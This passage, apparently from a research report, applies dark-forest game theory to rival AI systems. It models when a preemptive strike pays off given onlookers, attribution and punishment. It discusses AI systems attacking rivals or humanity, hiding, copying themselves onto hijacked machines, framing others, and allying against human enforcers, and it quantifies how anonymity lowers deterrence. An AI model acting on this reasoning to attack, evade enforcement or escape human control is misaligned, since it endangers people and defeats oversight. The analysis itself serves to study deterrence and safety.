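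Now suppose that agents nobody has noticed may also act. In the worst case for striking, one of them destroys the aggressor in the first step anyway, which makes the strike unnecessary. Others then attack the agent if it struck and protect it if it held back. Doing neither could then be ahead by almost 0.9 steps. If w is the probability that an unobserved agent acts at all, striking is the better choice under every belief about what such agents would do only while

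w ≤ 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

Above that limit, at least one belief makes another course better, even though the aggressor is certain to attack.

The limit also depends on how soon an unobserved agent could reply. Let n be the number of steps after the first, D the earliest of these in which a reply can land, and m the advantage of striking when nobody else acts. The limit is then

m/(m + 0.9(n − D)).

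Over six later steps, striking gives the agent an expected 4.89 steps and doing neither still gives 1.91, so m is 2.98.

| Earliest step in which a reply can land (D) | Highest chance of an unobserved agent acting at which striking is better under every belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.768 |

The later a reply to a strike comes, the fewer steps it has left to affect the outcome. A striker surrounded by possible witnesses therefore has less reason to strike than one whose nearest witness is light years away. An agent can only assume that D is greater than 1, because it can never rule out a nearby agent that it has failed to detect.

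The limit applies to an agent that has no idea how onlookers would respond to what it does. It is not a general threshold for how likely a witness must be before striking becomes a mistake. For example, an agent might think there was a 60% chance that a hidden enemy would attack it whatever it did. It should still strike the known aggressor, because the hidden enemy counts equally against striking and not striking.

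Dam states that the results "recommend no course", and they limit arguments for restraint in the same way. If doing neither looks better when only the two sides are considered, it stays better under every belief only while the chance that an unobserved agent acts is below some limit, which is always under one half. The one exception is an agent that knows every other course would destroy it.

In one of the paper's examples, onlookers make an unprovoked strike safer than leaving a peaceful neighbour alone. A strong hidden attacker has found the agent and can attack only once. If the agent does nothing, the strong attacker attacks it. If the agent strikes its neighbour, the strike reveals it to a weak hidden attacker, which attacks first but succeeds only 10% of the time. Because the agent may then already be gone, the strong attacker's expected gain from attacking it falls from 0.89 to 0.80.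 That is less than the 0.85 it could get elsewhere, so it attacks elsewhere. The agent can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it proves that the presence of onlookers doesn't by itself favour peace, because the effect depends on how they respond.

### Whether a crowd prevents war

Two papers on first contact with aliens, which have an author in common, reach nearly opposite conclusions. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) considers two civilizations on their own. It argues that people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers in a shared context, and that radio messages between stars provide neither. Two civilizations that can't communicate may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks because it fears the other will. Even knowing where an alien civilization is would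 be dangerous.

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if humanity found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that it hadn't found. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose astronomers had searched one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's stars. The chance of that region containing another civilization would be 0.01% if there were only one other in the galaxy, but 63% if there were 10,000. That many civilizations could hardly coexist unless something kept them from destroying each other, and that might protect humanity too. The trap disappears if each side concludes that the other is unlikely to attack.

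The weak point in Jebari and Asker's argument for expecting some restraint is that it doesn't establish how a crowd of civilizations would have survived. Its members might punish aggressors, but they might also hide from each other, as in Liu's novel, and still shoot whatever they find.

Other authors think onlookers would deter attacks directly. Dam reviews a 2013 paper by Janne Korhonen, who points out that an attacker has to be sure of several things at once, including that no undetected civilization will retaliate. If it is 95% sure of each of four such things, and they are independent, it still has a 19% chance of punishment (1 − 0.95⁴). Chao Yu argued in 2015 that a hunter who shoots a child may bring other hunters looking for the shooter. Yu advises staying hidden and not attacking first.

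### Witnesses on Earth

Rival AI systems on Earth are known to have onlookers. A cloud company that notices an attack from its own machines can switch them off. Security researchers can study how the attacker got in and publish the method so that defenders can close the hole. A strike that relies on a secret flaw may therefore work only once. Governments can seize equipment, arrest the attacker's owners or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centre. Other AI systems that detect an attack may treat it as evidence that they could be attacked next.

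An attacker would have to allow for witnesses it doesn't know about. Intelligence agencies don't publish a list of the networks they monitor, and the attacker might not notice small copies of a third AI system.

These witnesses are near, but verification still delays their replies. If each of Dam's steps were a month and the earliest answer took three months, the limit over six months would be 0.525 instead of 0.398. A late answer from witnesses, like late retaliation by the victim, does little to deter an agent that will have been shut down by then.

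Dam leaves open how onlookers respond, but we have some evidence about this on Earth. Most countries have laws against breaking into other people's computers, and none punishes a company for not breaking into a competitor's. An attacker should therefore expect worse treatment, on average, than a system that holds back. This difference supports restraint more than the theorem does. It is less reliable when the rivals belong to hostile states, since a government might reward a system for disabling an enemy's system.

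A hidden system gives up much of this protection. People can hardly punish a strike on a system they didn't know existed, and the victim can't report the strike without revealing itself. Hiding may make a strike less likely, but it also makes one easier to get away with. A small copy that relies entirely on hiding is close to the position of a civilization in the novel, at least relative to the rival that finds it.

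### Working out who struck

Working out who carried out an attack is harder for cyberattacks than for most attacks with physical weapons. An attacker can route an attack through a bystander's computers, copy another group's code and delete records. Tracing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took days, even though the developer of the agents behind it did not want to mislead investigators.

The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces of a North Korean hacking group, so an immediate counterattack could have hit the wrong country. Researchers at Kaspersky exposed the forgery within about a month. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence, but the charges led to no arrests at the time.

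Attackers can also hide behind one another. One of the papers that Dam reviews, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, studies a defender that can't be sure which of several possible attackers struck. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others have more reason to attack too. Suppose only two systems could have carried out an attack, and one attacks twice as often as the other. The defender should be about 67% sure that the more aggressive one did it. If the other starts to attack just as often, the figure falls to 50%. A defender that retaliates only when at least 60% sure would have punished the more aggressive system before but will now punish neither.

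The presence of other agents can start a war as well as prevent one. A third party that wanted the two rivals to fight could attack one and leave evidence pointing to the other, and the rivals' existing suspicion would make the evidence more believable. Luo Ji's chain of suspicion has no such third party, because it concerns two civilizations that know of no one else.

Still, anonymity is harder to keep after a decisive strike than after an ordinary hack. If there are only a few powerful AI systems and one suddenly fails, investigators have a short list of suspects. The attacker also has to use its advantage without drawing attention. Even the disguised attack in "The Silent War" would have to stay disguised for years, because records survive in many places. The attacker would risk punishment long after the target could no longer retaliate.

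### Whether anyone would answer

Knowing who struck isn't enough if nobody is able or willing to respond. Humans are the most obvious enforcers now, but a war between AI systems might also be a war against humans. In a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several would be safer for humanity, because some might share human values and humans could keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But they also warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long AI conflict.

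The same draft suggests that the first power-seeking AI to become strong enough would have reason to attack every other actor that might become superintelligent. Its model compares three lengths of time: the attack time the first system needs, the defence time the second needs, and the lag between them. The first system wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time.

In one of the draft's illustrations, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the probability of a single winner is at least 92%. Most of that probability comes from the lag, because the second system isn't ready in time to defend itself. Human governments already exist, so they have no such lag. If they could prepare a defence as fast as an AI could, an attack on them would succeed only when defence took longer than attack, which has a 22% chance under the same illustrative probabilities.

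That assumption is generous to governments, but it explains why an attacker would have to worry about them. The attacker could try to disable them along with its rival, but that would require a much larger attack with more ways to fail. The two rivals might also cooperate against human enforcers first and fight each other afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such an alliance would be.

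Enforcers don't have to be stronger than the rivals in every respect. A cloud company could never beat a superhuman AI at hacking, but it could cut the power to the building where the AI runs. AI systems also still depend on shared suppliers, who could refuse to sell to an attacker. This kind of enforcement works best on systems that are easy to find and can't yet supply themselves. It would be much weaker against a system that had already copied itself to hijacked machines around the world.

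Slow enforcement can also help. Dam cites a finding by Chassang and Padró i Miquel that when fear of the other side is the main reason to attack, the promise of outside intervention, even late intervention, makes peace easier to sustain. The prospect of late punishment still makes each side less likely to attack, and each side knows this about the other. But late punishment does little to deter an attacker that expects to control the enforcers by the time they act.

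Onlookers may each wait for somebody else to act. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Dam reports that Navarro and Pereau used it to ask whether anyone in a crowd of civilizations would destroy a newly discovered planet. The same calculation applies to punishment. Let b be what each onlooker gains if somebody punishes the attacker, and c what the one who does it loses. In the equilibrium where all N onlookers act with the same probability, the chance that at least one of them punishes is

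1 − (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

If c is a fifth of b, the chance that at least one onlooker punishes the strike is 96% with two onlookers and 83% with ten, and it stays above 80% however many there are. If c is nine tenths of b, the chance is 19% with two onlookers and approaches 10% as the crowd grows. Reducing the losses of those who punish therefore matters more than adding onlookers, which makes the problem slightly worse.

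An attacker can exploit the same reluctance by taking on its rivals one at a time. Che, Huang and Lim, in another 2026 paper in Dam's review, study an attacker with two possible victims. The attacker can divide and conquer them if the one it leaves alone thinks it is unlikely enough to be next. Surprisingly, making attacks take more resources can make this easier, perhaps because the bystander then doubts that the attacker would launch a second one. AI systems that want each other's protection would therefore do well to agree on when they will intervene before an attacker can reassure any of them.

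### Who could enforce a settlement

Punishment can also let rivals settle a dispute they would otherwise fight over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys resources, so some division of those resources would leave both sides better off than fighting. Wars happen when the sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep to the division.

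Goldstein writes about a war between AI systems and humanity, but rivals whose strength changes quickly would have the same trouble keeping a bargain. In the earlier example, an even war destroys a fifth of the resources, so each side can expect 40% of them by fighting. Suppose the resources arrive every year, the damage is permanent, and side A's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20% by next year. If A waits, side B can then offer it as little as 16%, because A could expect no more from a war.

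Over ten years, fighting now is worth 4 years' total supply of resources to A. Peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.16, or 2.44, even if B gives up everything in the first year. So A should attack, although a lasting equal split would give each side 5. B can't prevent this by promising to share, because it will have reason to break the promise once it is stronger. This is the general commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when each side can read the other's current intentions perfectly.

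An outside enforcer could prevent the war by guaranteeing A's later share. Suppose the two agree on an equal split, and let g be the chance that the enforcer upholds it after the first year. If it doesn't, A gets 16% a year. Peace is then better for A when

0.5 + 9[0.5g + 0.16(1 − g)] > 4,

or when g is above about 67%. The enforcer doesn't have to be perfect, but A must trust it well before anyone has tested it.

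Governments could write the split into contracts between the companies that own the systems, and courts could enforce those contracts as long as both companies are subject to the same law. Rivals in different countries would need their governments to agree first. Goldstein imagines AI systems protecting themselves by pooling money for AI police forces and using cyberattacks to punish systems that break the rules. Such a police force might understand an attack and respond to it faster than humans could. But if it were strong enough to control the most powerful systems, both rivals might reasonably fear it more than each other.

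An enforcer also needs a clear idea of what counts as a violation. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may struggle to agree on limits to war because such limits usually rest on similarities between the two sides, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Two AI systems have more in common, so they could both promise, for example, not to touch each other's stored weights or main data centres. The worst attacks may also be the easiest to forbid, because an outsider can recognise a wrecked data centre more easily than it can judge whether one system has been secretly stealing computing time from another.

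### The strike threshold with tracing and punishment

The following formula is this report's own extension of Ou's basic strike threshold, and all the inputs are illustrative. As before, q is the chance that a strike succeeds, M is the loss from destruction, and K is the other losses from striking. Let a be the chance that a failed strike is traced to the striker, and v the chance that third parties destroy the striker, whether or not its strike succeeds.

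The target can destroy the striker only if the strike fails, the target traces it, and the return strike works, which has a probability of a(1 − q)q. If third parties act independently of the target, the striker's total chance of destruction is

1 − (1 − a(1 − q)q)(1 − v).

Waiting still has an expected loss of rqM, where r is the chance that the rival attacks. Striking is therefore better when r is above

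[1 − (1 − a(1 − q)q)(1 − v)]/q + K/(qM).

With certain tracing (a = 1) and no punishment (v = 0), this becomes the basic threshold.

| Attack | q | a | v | K/M | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, always traced | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Unreliable, seldom traced | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Unreliable, seldom traced, with punishment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | about 1.00 |
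| Precise, hard to trace | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Precise, hard to trace, with punishment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

Anonymity makes even an unreliable weapon more tempting to use. With the same 30% success rate, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.38 when a failed strike is unlikely to reveal who launched it. A 20% chance of outside punishment raises the threshold to about 1, so the attack would almost never be worthwhile. The last two rows are more worrying because, without punishment, a precise and nearly untraceable strike is worthwhile for any system that sees more than a 2% chance of being attacked. The same 20% chance of punishment raises this threshold only to 27%.

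Punishment is less effective at deterring the precise strike because that strike removes more of the danger from the rival. To rule it out completely, v would have to be about 0.8. But for a moderately fearful system that puts the chance of attack at 14.5%, as in the earlier base-threat example, a v of about 0.1 makes waiting better. The rival faces the same punishment, so it should also become less likely to attack, which lowers the fear on both sides.

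The doubts about enforcement all affect v. If third parties have a 50% chance of identifying the striker, an 80% chance of then deciding to act and a 50% chance of succeeding, v is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. Better forensic tools raise only the chance of identification. If both rivals have already turned on humanity, all three chances may be close to zero, which would make the two precise cases in the table almost the same.

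Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence because it makes waiting dangerous too. Let u be the chance that third parties destroy a system that didn't strike, perhaps because somebody framed it. For the precise strike with v at 0.2, a u of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.27 to 0.16. If u is also 0.2, the threshold returns to 0.02, because even strong enforcers deter nobody when they punish the innocent as often as the guilty.
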